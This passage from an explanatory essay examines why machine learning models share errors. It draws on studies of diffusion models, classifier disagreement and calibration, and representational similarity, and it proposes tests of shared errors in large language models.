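A better test gives both models the same damaged picture and compares their repairs, as the grammar experiment did with strings. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* reports that models trained on disjoint sets repair slightly damaged pictures differently, but the size of the difference depends on the amount of training data. Models trained on 1,000 images or fewer corrected such pictures in almost unrelated directions, while with 10,000 or more images, the cosine similarity between the directions never fell below about 0.55.

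Face models also seem to share errors before they memorise. For linear models, Wang and colleagues' calculation splits the error in the same way as the earlier formulas for shared error. Averaged over samples, a model trained on too few images treats fine detail as noise and pulls its output towards the average face. Models trained on that many images tend to make this error whichever images they receive, so it corresponds to b. The rest of the error varies from sample to sample and corresponds to V_D. Deep networks showed the same general pattern. This shared error is the closest counterpart in natural data to that of the two grammar models, which both missed the deeper rules.

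### When disagreement equals error

Older research on natural images compared classifiers' answers instead of generated pictures. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers on separate sets of images until they fitted their training labels perfectly. The two classifiers disagreed on about as many test images as each got wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that this roughly holds even when both networks have the same training set. In their experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, described earlier, the disagreement rate was slightly higher than the error rate for networks trained on separate data and slightly lower for networks trained on the same data.

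This near-equality implies that the networks' errors are correlated. With two classes, two networks disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate of 10% and they disagree on 10% of the images, both must be wrong on 5%. Independent errors would coincide on only 1%.

Jiang and colleagues explain the equality by calibration. Suppose 80% of a very large group of trained networks call an image a cat and 20% call it a dog. The group is calibrated if 80% of all such images really show cats, and if the same holds for every other percentage. Two networks picked at random disagree on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of these images. If the group is calibrated, a single network is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, which also comes to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

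If only 60% of the images show cats, the networks say "cat" too often. They still disagree on 32% of the images, but the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. When most of the networks share an error, disagreement underestimates the error rate. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where networks trained on the same data disagreed less often than they erred. Jiang and colleagues proved that the average gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a measure of miscalibration. For networks trained on separate data, that measure was 0.044 and the actual gap was 0.012. For networks trained on the same data from different starting values, the measure was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030.

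Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, criticised this explanation. They pointed out that the calibration condition is so strong that it almost immediately implies the equality. The method is meant to estimate error without labels, but checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, so the argument is circular. They also found that groups of networks become less calibrated as their members disagree more, which is when a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity to their list of caveats after reading a draft of the note. Nakkiran and Bansal had already warned that the equality fails on images unlike the training data.

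Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects after labelling 30% of the cats "object". The network then called about 30% of new cats objects. If two such networks, trained on separate samples, made this mistake independently, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cats. That matches their accuracy on test labels with the same noise, but their true accuracy is 70%. If every cat in every sample had the wrong label, the networks would nearly always agree about cats and nearly always be wrong. Disagreement can therefore estimate error relative to the generator without revealing the generator's artefacts.

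### Overlapping data and overlapping tasks

In 2025, a team at Duke University varied how much two models had in common and measured the similarity of their internal representations with CKA. In one set of experiments, the models had the same task and the same amount of data, but the fraction of training items in common ranged from none to all. In another, the number of common tasks rose along with the common data. In a third, both models trained on identical images from a dataset that the team had built, and only the tasks differed. The table gives the ends of the straight lines that the team fitted to the results:

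| What the models shared | Models and test data | CKA with no overlap | CKA with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Data | Image classifiers, Tiny ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Data | Small language models, Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Data and tasks | CIFAR-100 classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Data and tasks | CIFAR-100 classifiers, handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.70 |
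| Tasks only, with identical images | Image classifiers, the team's own images | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Models that shared data or tasks usually had more similar representations, and sharing tasks could have a much larger effect than sharing data. The fourth row is an exception, which the team attributes to classifiers with more classes spreading their representations more widely. A revised version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, reports clear effects for classification and weaker ones for language generation. It also finds that images altered to fool one vision model fool another more often when the two models have similar representations.

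Whether different tasks lead to similar representations probably depends on whether they need the same hidden information. This may help explain why the last row seems to conflict with Park's map world, where models with no task in common had a CKA of about 0.85. Park's models reached that score only after training on two tasks each, and all the tasks depended on the same coordinates. Two image classifiers, by contrast, can use quite separate features of the same image.

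The Duke results also seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that a common training set made only a small difference. Part of the conflict arises because the Duke trend is very regular but small. For CIFAR-100, the fitted line accounts for 98% of the variation in average similarity, but full overlap raises that similarity by only 0.12 on the CKA scale, about a fifth of the distance from 0.45 to a perfect score. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, sharing the data removed about an eighth of the disagreement. In both studies, models without common data were already fairly similar, and models with the same data remained fairly different.

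The two studies also measured different things. A model's answer changes only when its representation of an input crosses the boundary between two classes, so many internal differences don't affect answers. CKA detects these differences but can exaggerate the effect of a shared task. According to *Dogs aren't Cars*, when the test images cover many categories, CKA mostly measures whether both models can tell the categories apart. Testing only on dog breeds removed this signal and revealed disagreements within the category. Neither study isolates errors about rare items, where a shared sample should matter most.

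### The objection to toy worlds

Researchers use toy worlds because they can separate the causes of agreement there, but that separation may make the results a poor guide to natural data. A simple grammar can encode that "dog" is a noun and "bark" a verb, as Jumelet and Zuidema note, but not that dogs are more likely to bark than cats. Most of the mistakes that matter in language models are about content of this kind. The causes may also reinforce each other in natural text. If people tend to write down simple misconceptions, and simple answers are easiest for networks to learn, an artefact of the text and a learning bias will push models towards the same error. A toy world built to contain only one of these causes would miss this interaction. Most of the models in synthetic experiments are also tiny, and a much larger model might learn the rules that they missed.

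The best evidence that the results carry over is that some have already appeared in very different kinds of data. Favero and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed memorisation in their random grammar, in CIFAR-10 photographs, in Wikipedia text, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion when they trained it further on captioned images. Their explanation for the delay doesn't depend on grammar. The grammar also made the models' errors easier to identify. Before memorising, models trained on photographs of faces produced pictures with inconsistent features, but nobody can list the rules of a face and count which ones a model has broken. The grammar's rules are known, so the researchers could show that models trained on it had learned the local rules but missed the global ones.

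This reply works for the timing of memorisation and for the general order in which models learn coarse and fine structure. It works less well for text, because the largest Wikipedia sample had about 262,000 characters, less than a typical novel, and the experiment measured when single models began to copy, not whether two models agreed. It doesn't help with the size of an effect, or with errors that come from what people believe, since random grammars contain no beliefs.

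Some designs combine features of toy and natural data. Jumelet and Zuidema derive their grammar from real books, so the text it generates has realistic word frequencies and its exact probabilities can still be computed. Hubble plants texts in a real corpus, which gives up exact probabilities but keeps everything else about natural text. Planting is probably better for studying shared errors in language models, because the experimenter knows which planted statements are false and how often each appears.

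### Predictions for large language models

Recent measurements leave little doubt that large language models share errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. These results suggest that the shared errors come mainly from text that all the companies use, similar further training or a common learning bias. If quirks of each company's own data were the main cause, models from the same company should be more alike.

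Other measurements of agreement are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of that correlation comes from the unpredictability of the events, because two perfect forecasters would both say 70% for an event with a 70% chance, and their errors would be identical whatever happened. Ali (2026) compared 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model.

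None of these studies controlled the training data, so they can't test the synthetic experiments' predictions. A developer could test those predictions by removing copied passages from a corpus, splitting it in half, and training two models on each half.

The first prediction is that models trained on the same half will share more errors than models trained on different halves, with the largest difference for facts that appear only a few dozen times. If the difference were just as large for very common facts, the simple account of sampling quirks would be wrong.

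The second prediction is that models should share more errors when the false text they learn from is consistent. The developer could repeat one false answer to a question throughout both halves of the corpus, and plant the same number of false answers to another question, all different. Models trained on different halves should often give the same wrong answer to the first question but rarely to the second, even though the corpus contains the same amount of false text about each.

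The third prediction comes from the results on the faces and the grammar. If the developer keeps training each model on its half of the text for many passes, models trained on different halves should begin to diverge when they start reproducing passages word for word, while models trained on the same half should diverge much less.
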